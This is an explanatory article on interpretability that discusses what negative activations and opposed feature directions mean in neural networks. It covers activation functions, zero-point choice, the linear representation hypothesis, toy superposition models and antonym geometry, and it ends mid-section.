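# Opposed features and the meaning of negative activations in neural networks

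## What the sign of an activation can mean

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what these numbers represent, usually describe each one by what makes it large. For example, they might search a large collection of texts for the passages that give one unit its highest values, find that most are about ships, and call the unit a ship neuron. But many activations can also be negative, and a label based on the highest values gives no information about what negative values mean. A strongly negative value might represent the opposite of the labeled concept, its absence, a different concept, or nothing that the network uses.

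### Vectors, features and neurons

The list of numbers that a network holds at one point in its computation is an activation vector, $x$. With $d$ entries, it is a point in a $d$-dimensional activation space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and most work in the field assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in that space, meaning a vector of length one. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, put the assumption this way:

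$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is on this input, and $b$ is a constant vector, the bias. The projection $p = d \cdot x$ measures how far $x$ lies along a direction $d$. It is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The projection is positive when $x$ has a component in the direction of $d$ and negative when that component points the opposite way.

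Language models of the transformer type cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector $h$ for each token, the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back. Part of each layer is an MLP, a block of thousands of neurons, and in its simplest form a neuron does this:

$$a = \sigma(w_{\text{in}} \cdot h + b), \qquad h \leftarrow h + a\, w_{\text{out}}$$

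The number inside the brackets is the pre-activation, $\sigma$ is the activation function, and $a$ is the neuron's activation. The vector $w_{\text{out}}$ is the same for every input, so *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) treats a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". A negative activation reverses the direction of the neuron's contribution, so a neuron at −2 changes the residual stream exactly as a neuron with output vector $-w_{\text{out}}$ would at +2.

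Single neurons often respond to jumbles. One neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. To find cleaner units they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rebuilds activation vectors out of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its general form is

$$z = \sigma\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, z + b_d$$

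Each entry of $z$ is a latent. Its encoder vector (its row of $W_e$) determines when it is active, and its decoder vector (its column of $W_d$) is what it contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$ to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping most latents at zero. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons.

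To test a direction by steering, a researcher adds a multiple of its vector $v$ to the residual stream while the model runs, $h \leftarrow h + c\,v$, and watches how the output changes. The number $c$ can be positive or negative. The *Neuron Persona Library* took the output vector of each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in the open model Qwen3-8B, added it once with a positive $c$ and once with a negative $c$, and asked the model each time who it was. The model gave an identity other than an AI in 34,220 of the 884,736 replies. For example, it said it was a smallpox virus when one neuron's vector was added with a positive $c$.

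### ReLU, GELU and SiLU below zero

A neuron's activation function determines how much it can represent with a negative number. The rectified linear unit, ReLU, is $\max(x, 0)$. The Gaussian error linear unit, GELU, is $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $x$. GELU can be viewed as a smoothed ReLU, according to *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016). The sigmoid linear unit, SiLU, also known as Swish, is $x / (1 + e^{-x})$.

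| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

GELU and SiLU are negative for every negative input. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) shows that as the input decreases from zero, both functions fall to a minimum and then rise back towards zero. SiLU's minimum is about −0.28, at an input near −1.28. GELU's minimum is shallower, about −0.17, and GELU then approaches zero much faster, which is why the two functions differ so much at −3.

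Because of the dip, SiLU maps pre-activations of −6 and −0.03 to nearly the same value, about −0.015, so you can't tell from a small negative activation whether the neuron was far below its threshold or right next to it. Such cases are common. In the networks that *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017) examined, a large percentage of pre-activations lay between −5 and 0, the region of the dip.

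Researchers had little reason to look at the negative side of a ReLU neuron, because pre-activations of −1 and −3 both give 0 and have the same effect on the rest of the network. If a researcher ranks texts by the neuron's activation, all the texts with negative pre-activations tie at 0. The slope is also zero for negative inputs, so a training input that leaves the neuron at −3 gives no signal to move it to −1 or −5. *IGLU* (2026) describes this problem, which is usually called "dying ReLU". Bricken and colleagues used ReLU both in the model they studied and in the SAE they studied it with, so neither could produce a negative activation. Later SAE designs mostly kept the restriction. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue that it discards half of the representation space, and they built an SAE whose latents can be negative.

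The residual stream isn't limited to nonnegative values, even in a network with ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron can't output a negative number, but its output vector can have negative entries, and the sum of many such vectors can be positive or negative along any direction.

On their own, GELU and SiLU would have given researchers little reason to stop focusing on positive activations, since their outputs can reach 3 or 30 but never fall below −0.28. With gating, negative activations can be large too. Current models mostly use SwiGLU, which multiplies the SiLU output by a second number computed from the same input, and the product can be large with either sign. Yeh (2026), in *SwiGLU*, calls this arrangement standard in many frontier language models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B exert most of their influence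 when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

Ignoring a neuron's most negative activations can hide part of what it does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" when the model recalls the password cracker John the Ripper and when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's activation is negative in both cases, so it adds its output vector with the sign reversed. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Some researchers now describe a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and call each sign a pole. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job.

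### Three relations that pass for opposition

Two features can be "opposed" in their geometry, in their effect on each other, or in their meaning. They can be opposed in any one of these ways without being opposed in the other two. People easily confuse the three, partly because they all involve a minus sign.

Two vectors are geometrically opposed, or antipodal, when their cosine similarity is close to −1. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle, and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. For example, a small network might store "this text is Korean" along $d$ and "this text is an HTTP request" along $-d$, even though the two are not opposites in meaning. As long as no text contains both, neither feature suppresses the other. On an HTTP request, a ReLU unit that detects Korean gets a negative pre-activation, but its activation would have been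 zero anyway.

Inhibition occurs when one unit, or one part of the input, lowers another unit's activation through the weights. Suppose a neuron for the programming language Python has a pre-activation of 2 if the word "python" appears, minus 3 if the text is about a zoo. The word alone gives 2, but in a zoo text it gives −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Zoos are not the opposite of programming, and the network may well represent its zoo and programming-language features as directions at right angles.

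Semantic opposites are concepts that people treat as opposite in meaning, such as hot and cold. A network could represent hot and cold as two directions at right angles, with a separate detector for each and no weight between the detectors. The phrase "hot soup on a cold day" would then activate both detectors.

A cosine of −1 is therefore not evidence that two features mean opposite things, nor is a negative weight evidence that their directions are antipodal, so each claim has to be measured separately.

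### Four readings of a negative value

Suppose positive values along a direction represent heat, and some inputs have strongly negative values. The negative values might represent the opposite concept, cold. They might represent an unrelated concept, such as Korean text, that shares the dimension because the network has too few dimensions to give each concept its own. They might mean only that the input is unrelated to heat, in which case text about tax law, chess or prime numbers would have a value of −1. Or they might have no function, because nothing later in the network responds to them.

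A researcher can tell the four possibilities apart by combining two checks. The first is to see what the inputs with the most negative activations have in common. The second is to replace those activations with the value for a neutral input, which may be zero, and see what happens to the output.

| Reading | What the most negative inputs share | Effect of overwriting the negative value |
|---|---|---|
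| Meaningful opposite | A property that people treat as opposite to the positive one | The opposite property fades: cold becomes neutral |
| Unrelated second concept | A property with no such relation to the positive one | The second concept fades |
| Absence | Only the lack of the positive feature | The output shifts towards the positive feature |
| No function | Anything, including a clear pattern | None |

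The last row is the reason to intervene. A pattern in the inputs shows that information is present, but a network may never use that information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the literature for often conflating the claim that information is present (representation formation) with the claim that the network uses it (representation use). If an intervention that overwrites a value damages the output, the value had an effect, but one still has to look at the inputs and at the particular damage to learn whether it stood for cold or for Korean.

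Intermediate cases help distinguish an axis with opposite concepts at its ends from one with unrelated concepts. Lukewarm should fall between hot and cold on a temperature axis, but no concept lies halfway between hot and Korean. If those two shared an axis, an input that is both hot and Korean would project near zero, and the activation would show neither.

Absence and lack of function are also easy to confuse, and a ReLU neuron can show both at once. The neuron outputs zero whenever its pre-activation is negative, which signals to the rest of the network that the feature is absent, but the size of the negative value has no effect.

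In newer models, the meaning of an activation's sign may also depend on how far the activation is from zero. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations to zero on each pass through their model, its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 percent. A slightly negative activation in that model probably does very little, whatever the same neuron does when its activation is strongly negative. The percentage doesn't apply to other models, though. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss across 23 models and found that the share of neurons a model must keep per token varies with its size, from 37.9 percent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 percent in the largest.

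### Where zero lies

All four readings take for granted that "negative" is a fact about the network. Often it is a fact about where someone put zero.

Suppose texts about men have a projection of 4 on some direction, texts about women 2, and texts that mention neither 3. Every raw value is positive, so a researcher who looks only at signs would conclude that the direction has no negative side. Subtracting the mean of 3 puts the men's texts at +1, the women's at −1 and the neutral ones at 0, which looks like a signed axis for gender. This shift doesn't require any change in what the network computes, because if the next layer computes $Wx + c$, it can be rewritten as $W(x - m) + (c + Wm)$, which gives the same outputs for any vector $m$.

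The mean isn't a neutral choice either, because it depends on the texts. If a collection has nine texts about men for every one about women, and no others, the mean is 3.8. After subtracting it, texts about men score +0.2 and texts about women score −1.8, so the same direction looks like a detector of women with its sign reversed.

Centring changes the angles between vectors as well as the signs of activations. Let hot be the vector (3, 1) and cold (3, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.8, so they point in similar directions. Subtracting their shared part, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine similarity is −1. Any two distinct vectors point in opposite directions once their midpoint is subtracted, so if two groups look like opposites after centring on them, the centring itself produced that result. In the gender example, the evidence for opposition comes from the neutral texts,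 which sit at 3, halfway between the texts about men and those about women. If the neutral texts had been at 2, along with the texts about women, the direction would mark men, and the value for texts about women would mean the absence of that feature.

Researchers often move the zero point, usually without remarking on it. Classical dictionary learning often starts by centring the data, as Zhu and colleagues point out. Bricken and colleagues' SAE subtracts the same learned vector from every activation before encoding it, so training determines where the SAE's zero lies. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah describes a feature's intensity as movement along a ray that starts at zero, and adds in passing that a bias can shift the zero point for all features.

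Zero has a clearer meaning for a neuron's activation, because a neuron at zero adds nothing to the residual stream, whatever coordinates are used. But zero need not be the neuron's typical activation. *Rethinking Activation Functions* (Liu, 2026) shows that ReLU, GELU and SiLU produce mostly positive outputs, so the mean is above zero, and that models can use task-relevant information in this offset. If later layers have adapted to a neuron that usually contributes 0.5, then a contribution of 0 is below what they usually receive.

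According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the idea that networks represent concepts linearly is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If two representations count as the same when they differ only by a constant shift, the raw sign of an activation can't be interpreted, because a shift can change it.

### The linear representation hypothesis for binary contrasts

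In one setting, both the sign and zero have definite meanings. The linear representation hypothesis is the informal idea that language models represent high-level concepts as directions. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, with no single definition. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines it precisely for concepts with two values, such as male and female.

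By its last step, a language model has turned the context, for example "Long live the", into a vector $\lambda$. Every word $y$ that might come next has its own vector, $\gamma(y)$, and its probability is proportional to $\exp(\lambda \cdot \gamma(y))$. Adding the same constant vector to every $\gamma(y)$ multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when the model normalises the probabilities. The word vectors therefore have no fixed zero, and only the differences between them affect the probabilities.

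So Park and colleagues define a concept through differences. They take pairs of words that differ in the concept and in nothing else, such as king and queen or man and woman, and they give the concept an order, male⇒female. The concept has a linear representation if one vector $\bar{\gamma}$ fits every pair:

$$\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king}) = \alpha\,\bar{\gamma}, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

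The scale $\alpha$ may vary from pair to pair but must be positive. If it could be negative, the difference from woman to man would also qualify, along with the difference from man to woman. Reversing the order of the concept's two values reverses the vector.

The meaning of the sign follows in one line. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and taking the logarithm gives

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\, \lambda \cdot \bar{\gamma}$$

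Negative projections on $\bar{\gamma}$ mean the opposite of positive ones by construction. A context with a positive projection makes "queen" more likely than "king", a negative projection makes "king" more likely, and a projection of zero makes them equally likely. Adding the same constant to every word vector does not change the differences between them, so the zero point does not move.

Real models fit the definition approximately. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. For 26 of them, the word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation of a thing to its part. They also projected passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia onto the French⇒Spanish direction. As predicted, the French passages fell below zero and the Spanish ones above it, while the male⇒female direction did not separate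 the two languages. Finally, they steered the model with the male⇒female vector. Without steering, the most likely next word after "Long live the" was "king". As they added more of the vector, "queen" became the most likely and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. They used only positive multiples of the vector in this experiment, although their theorem also covers negative ones.

The equation describes the vector just before the output. Lee and colleagues point out that the theoretical guarantees hold only there, while most empirical work on directions concerns intermediate layers. A single pair of words also doesn't determine which concept a direction represents. As *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) observes, king and queen differ in gender, first letter and rank in a deck of cards, so it takes many pairs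 to identify which contrast the direction tracks.

The contrast that seems natural to a person may also be the wrong one to look for in a model. Lee and colleagues describe how researchers looked for the board state inside a model trained on Othello game records. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off an activation vector, told black pieces from white with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When the researchers trained the probes to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's, accuracy reached 99 percent.

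Many concepts have no second value. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether a text is about an animal. No word pairs with "dog" the way "queen" pairs with "king", so the definition by pairs does not apply and gives no meaning to the negative end of an animal direction.

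## Unrelated features at opposite ends of one dimension in a toy model

If a network has more features to represent than it has dimensions, it can put two unrelated features at opposite ends of one dimension. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small trained networks do this when features are rarely active. They use the word superposition for any case where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They generated the features themselves as random numbers, so they knew exactly what each network had to represent. Nobody can measure superposition exactly in a real model, because that would require a complete list of the features the model has learned (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, 2025).

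### The model and its loss

The input is a list $x$ of $n$ features. Each feature is 0 with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$, and the network uses the same direction to write the feature and to read it back. Substituting the first equation into the second gives the reconstruction of a single feature:

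$$x'_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\lVert W_i \rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The sum is the interference, meaning everything that other features add to the readout of feature $i$. It would vanish if all the directions were at right angles, but only $m$ directions can be. Training minimises the squared error, with a weight $I_i$ for the importance of each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

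When only feature $j$ is active, the correct output for feature $i$ is 0. If the two features' directions have a positive dot product, the readout of feature $i$ is above zero, which is an error. If the dot product is negative, the readout is below zero and ReLU raises it to the correct value of 0. Negative interference therefore causes no error as long as only one feature is active at a time, whether the cosine similarity is −0.1 or −1. Without the ReLU, interference of either sign causes error, and Elhage and colleagues explain that a purely linear model never gains from representing more features than it has dimensions.

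### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and the network has no bias. The antipodal solution is $W = [1, -1]$, so the network encodes the features as $h = x_1 - x_2$ and reconstructs them as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$.

| $x_1, x_2$ | Probability | $h$ | Reconstruction | Squared error |
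|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.0475 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.0475 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The only errors come from the last row, where the two features cancel and the network gives the same output as when neither is active. The expected error is 0.0025 × 2 = 0.005. If the dimension represented only $x_1$ and the network always output 0 for $x_2$, the error would be 1 whenever $x_2$ was active, or 0.05 on average, ten times as much. Always outputting 0.05 for $x_2$ instead would only lower that to 0.0475.

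The gain depends on both the opposite directions and the ReLU. If the network stored $x_1 + x_2$, a value of 1 could come from either feature. The best guess would be 0.5 for each, and the expected error would be 0.0475 again. A linear readout of $x_1 - x_2$, even with the best scale and bias, also has an expected error of 0.0475.

In general, the antipodal error is $2\,P(x_1 = x_2 = 1)$, twice the probability that both features are active. For independent features that are each active with probability $p$, this is $2p^2$, while ignoring one feature gives an error of $p$. The antipodal error is therefore 10 times smaller when $p$ is 5 percent and 50 times smaller when $p$ is 1 percent. If the features are never active together, the error is zero however common they are, even if each is active 40 percent of the time.

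When feature values range from 0 to 1, as in the original experiments, co-occurrence causes less error because the features only partly cancel. Values of 0.9 and 0.4 give $h = 0.5$, and the network outputs 0.5 and 0. The squared error is 0.32, twice the square of the smaller value. If each feature is active 5 percent of the time, the antipodal solution has an average error of about 0.0008 over all inputs, compared with 0.0167 for a solution that always outputs 0 for $x_2$.

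The best solution also depends on the features' relative importance. If the features are again 0 or 1, but errors on $x_2$ count only $I$ times as much as errors on $x_1$, the antipodal solution has a loss of $0.0025(1 + I)$ and ignoring $x_2$ has a loss of $0.05I$. Ignoring $x_2$ therefore gives the lower loss of the two when $I$ is below about 0.053, although near that point a weight between −1 and 0 does better than either. Elhage and colleagues compared the same fixed solutions for their own features and found that the best one switches abruptly as importance and sparsity vary, which they call a phase change. They also saw an abrupt switch in trained networks, using ten networks for each combination of importance and sparsity.

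### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Larger networks also produced antipodal pairs. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, in which each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were always active, the network represented only the five most important, as a linear model would. As the features became sparser, the network represented more of them, at first in exact antipodal pairs, starting with the less important features. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features came in antipodal pairs over a wide range of sparsity, so each took up half a dimension on average.

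At other levels of sparsity, features formed larger groups, with three in a triangle in two dimensions, four in a tetrahedron in three, or five in a pentagon in two. All the overlaps in a triangle or a tetrahedron are negative, with cosines of −1/2 and −1/3. In a pentagon, neighbouring features have a positive cosine of 0.31, and the networks learned a slightly negative bias that cut off the resulting noise. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses the same model with equally important features, describes a partial regime in which some features overlap and others get no direction. Elhage and colleagues warn that the geometry seems "too elegant to be true" and may partly be a quirk of their model.

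### Which features end up opposite each other

Features in real data are rarely independent, so Elhage and colleagues also generated correlated sets, whose features are all active or all inactive together, and anticorrelated sets, in which at most one feature is active at a time. The trained networks represented correlated features at right angles when they had room. With less room, they placed the features' directions close together, and with even less, they represented only the features' sum, along a single direction. The directions of anticorrelated features tended to overlap, usually with a negative dot product.

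The two-feature calculation shows why. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always active together, 5 percent of the time, the antipodal solution has an error of 0.1, twice the error from ignoring one of them. Storing their sum and reading each feature as half of it would give no error.

In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network with three dimensions two correlated sets of three features each. Training often produced an octahedron, in which the three features of a set were at right angles to one another and each was exactly opposite a feature from the other set. As examples of correlated sets, they suggest fur, ears and eyes for animals, and corners, windows and doors for buildings. With those sets, fur might end up opposite windows, even though the only relation between the two is that they belong to groups of features that are rarely active together.

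The toy model's features are random numbers with no meaning, so opposite meanings can't be why they form pairs. Two directions in a real network may likewise have a cosine of −1 only because their features rarely occur together, even if those features do mean opposite things. A noun is either singular or plural, so those two features could share a dimension without error, just as fur and windows could. But hot and cold often occur in the same text, which by the toy model's logic is a reason for them not to share a dimension.

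### Opposite directions that look like inhibition

The hidden vector $h$ in the toy model differs from a layer of neurons because it has no activation function. Negative values are therefore preserved, and rotating $h$ along with the weights leaves the outputs unchanged. Elhage and colleagues compare it to word embeddings and the residual stream. A single ReLU neuron couldn't represent an antipodal pair, because $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ is 0 whenever $x_2$ is active alone. But two ReLU neurons in the next layer could read the pair if their input weights pointed in opposite directions along the shared dimension. GELU neurons could read it nearly as well when the signals are strong.

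The negative connection between the two features is interference, though someone who read only the weights might mistake it for inhibition, because the direct effect of $x_2$ on the readout of $x_1$ is −1. Setting that effect to 0 would change nothing when only one feature is active, and setting it to 0 in both directions would remove the error when both are. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies such connections, which *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) defines as irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. In the 2025 toy model, a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it was part of the computation the network was trained to do. This suggests that in real networks, a large negative weight between two features is evidence of suppression only if the weight helps the model on inputs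 where it matters. Many connections would fail this test, since Turner, Wu and Batson report that many feature pairs joined by a weight in Claude 3.5 Haiku were never active together across millions of tokens.

### The 2026 dispute over superposition

The toy model shows that a network can pack unrelated features together, and for several years most interpretability researchers believed that real networks did this throughout. In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped find the original evidence for this, argued that he and others had misread it.

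The evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature in it that seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in spare capacity, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. An even better-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now attributes this to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

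His retrained vision models are stronger evidence, because they test what happens when space is short. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, where he had earlier found almost none. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things. This is evidence against expecting real neurons to behave like the toy model's dimensions, where a shortage of space produces antipodal pairs. It conflicts less with the paper as a whole. Most of the paper's experiments use independent features, which have no broader category in common, but when features were correlated and space was short, the networks merged them, and a general car neuron closely resembles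 such a merger.

For language models, Cammarata relies on his estimate that most neuron poles have one main function. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as SAE latents do.

The best reply to Cammarata is that a network can have superposition even if each of its neurons has a single clear job, because superposition means having more features than dimensions, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues. Qwen3-8B's 442,368 MLP neurons all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 of their output vectors can be at right angles to one another. Many of the vectors may be near-duplicates, but even a single layer has 12,288 of them, three for every dimension. Turner and colleagues similarly argue that even a perfect set of learned features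 would have to pass through the low-dimensional stream, so the connections between them would overlap.

Cammarata's evidence therefore counts against superposition as the explanation for messy neurons, but has little bearing on the residual stream. He concedes in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. They may matter more in bigger models, since inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest to keep its predictions nearly unchanged.

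*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, November 2026) proposed a division that fits both sides' evidence. In a well-trained network near its full capacity, Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. One reason is that compression is needed much more in the stream. Another is that neurons can filter out the stream's noise. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64, so if 100 features are active, their combined interference with the readout of another feature is around 0.16, compared with a reading of 1 for an active feature. A neuron with a threshold can filter out interference that small. If the neurons mixed features as well, they would add errors of their own, and Linsefors doubts that correcting those errors would be worthwhile. Linsefors also cites results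 from VPD, Goodfire's method for splitting a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLPs than there were neurons.

A 2025 toy model that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons is a weaker counterexample than it first appeared. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* attributes the model's success to its noisy residual stream, which mixed the inputs and so changed the network's task. The advantage disappeared without this mixing.

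The hardest objection for Linsefors to answer is that language models seem to store far more facts than they have neurons. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that models need on the order of $F \log F$ parameters to store $F$ facts, which is close to the theoretical optimum. If the constant factor is about one and the logarithm is to base 2, a layer of 10,000 neurons with 8,000 weights each, or 80 million parameters, could store over three million facts, which is hundreds per neuron. Garcia and colleagues also built MLPs that store facts this efficiently without any training, and used them inside transformer blocks. Elhage and colleagues had earlier trained a small ReLU layer to compute absolute values in superposition, which shows that this kind of computation is possible at least in a toy model.

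Different facts can share a neuron without unrelated features sharing it. The "John" neuron, for instance, adds the same name for two different facts. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. They also found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. This favors Linsefors's view, although a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions, which is how an antipodal pair behaves.

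If Linsefors is right, unrelated antipodal pairs are more likely among directions in the residual stream than between the two signs of one neuron. But superposition in the stream doesn't guarantee such pairs. Antipodal pairs alone fit only two features into each dimension, so a model with a hundred features per dimension would need many directions that are only nearly orthogonal. Trained SAEs do contain antipodal pairs, but the paired latents are active on a large share of tokens, whereas independent features in the toy model pair up when they are rare.

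All these positions also assume that a feature is a direction and that distance along it measures intensity. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that, when added at four different lengths, made a language model perform four different tasks. If a vector's length can change which concept it expresses, different negative values on one dimension, such as −1 and −3, might also stand for different things. Hewitt optimized the vector to have this effect, so the experiment shows how a model can respond to a vector, but not whether models store their own features that way.

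## Whether opposite meanings get opposite directions

In measurements on real language models, antonyms usually have similar vectors, and only the part in which they differ points in opposite directions. This is one reason to doubt that the vector for "hot" equals minus the vector for "cold". Another reason, from the toy model, is that hot and cold often occur in the same text.

### Why "hot" is not minus "cold"

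Models learn word vectors from the contexts words appear in, and opposites appear in similar contexts. "The water is hot" and "the water is cold" give the two words the same context, as *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out, so standard embedding models place "hot" and "cold" close together. A word's nearest neighbour can even be its antonym, according to *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (2022).

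The earlier example of hot as (3, 1) and cold as (3, −1) fits this description. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and differ only in the second coordinate. The first coordinate could represent everything the words share, such as being adjectives for temperature, and the second the contrast between them. Negating cold gives (−3, 1), which has a cosine similarity of −0.8 with hot. This is much further from hot than cold is, because negation reverses what the words share as well as the contrast. To get from cold to hot, you have to add their difference, (0, 2).

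That difference defines an axis, and other words also have positions on it. If "steam" is (2, 0.7) and "ice" is (2, −0.9), their positions are 0.7 and −0.9, although the cosine between the two vectors is 0.73.

Any two vectors of equal length can be written as $s + t$ and $s - t$, where $s$ is their midpoint and $t$ is half their difference. The two parts are at right angles, so

$$\cos(s+t,\; s-t) = \frac{\lVert s \rVert^2 - \lVert t \rVert^2}{\lVert s \rVert^2 + \lVert t \rVert^2}$$

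The cosine between two opposite words' vectors is 0.8 when the part they share is three times as long as the part that has opposite signs, 0 when the two parts are equally long, and −1 only when the words share nothing. Antonyms share a lot. *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (Luisto, 2026) starts from a linguist's definition of antonyms as words with the same contextually relevant properties except for one. Luisto compared antonym pairs with synonym pairs in several embedding models and found similar distributions of cosines.

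Luisto's results also count against a single direction for antonymy itself. A linear classifier told antonym pairs from synonym pairs with 47 to 52 percent accuracy when no word appeared in both the training and the test pairs, while a small neural network reached up to 85 percent. One likely reason is that the order of the words in a pair is arbitrary. The classifier would have to treat hot minus cold and cold minus hot alike, but it relies on a weighted sum of the vector's entries, which changes sign when the vector is negated. Antonym pairs also contrast different properties, such as temperature or wealth, so there is little reason for hot minus cold to resemble rich minus poor.

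A language model that processes both words together can still represent that they are opposites. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, found that cosine similarity in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B hardly distinguished antonyms from synonyms or random pairs. But when they put word pairs into short neutral sentences and trained linear probes on the activations, the probes recognized antonym pairs with up to 98 percent accuracy. The probes identified a relation between two words, and a model can represent that relation without having a hot–cold axis.

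Models don't seem to process the word "not" by reversing a vector. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied phrases such as "not gas" in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. By layer 4, a single direction separated negated phrases from plain ones almost perfectly, which suggests the models add a common "not" vector to the vector for "gas". Attention in the middle layers then raised the scores of alternatives, such as "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". Reversing the vector would be a poor way to get these answers, since something that isn't a gas could be a liquid or a solid.

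### Axes built from antonym pairs

Researchers have long used differences between antonyms to measure other words. *SemAxis* (2018) defined 732 such axes in word embeddings. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, applied the method to the embedding matrices of language models, which hold the vector that each token has before the first layer. They built each axis from ten pairs, such as good–bad and great–awful:

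$$d = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \frac{a_j^+ - a_j^-}{\lVert a_j^+ - a_j^- \rVert}$$

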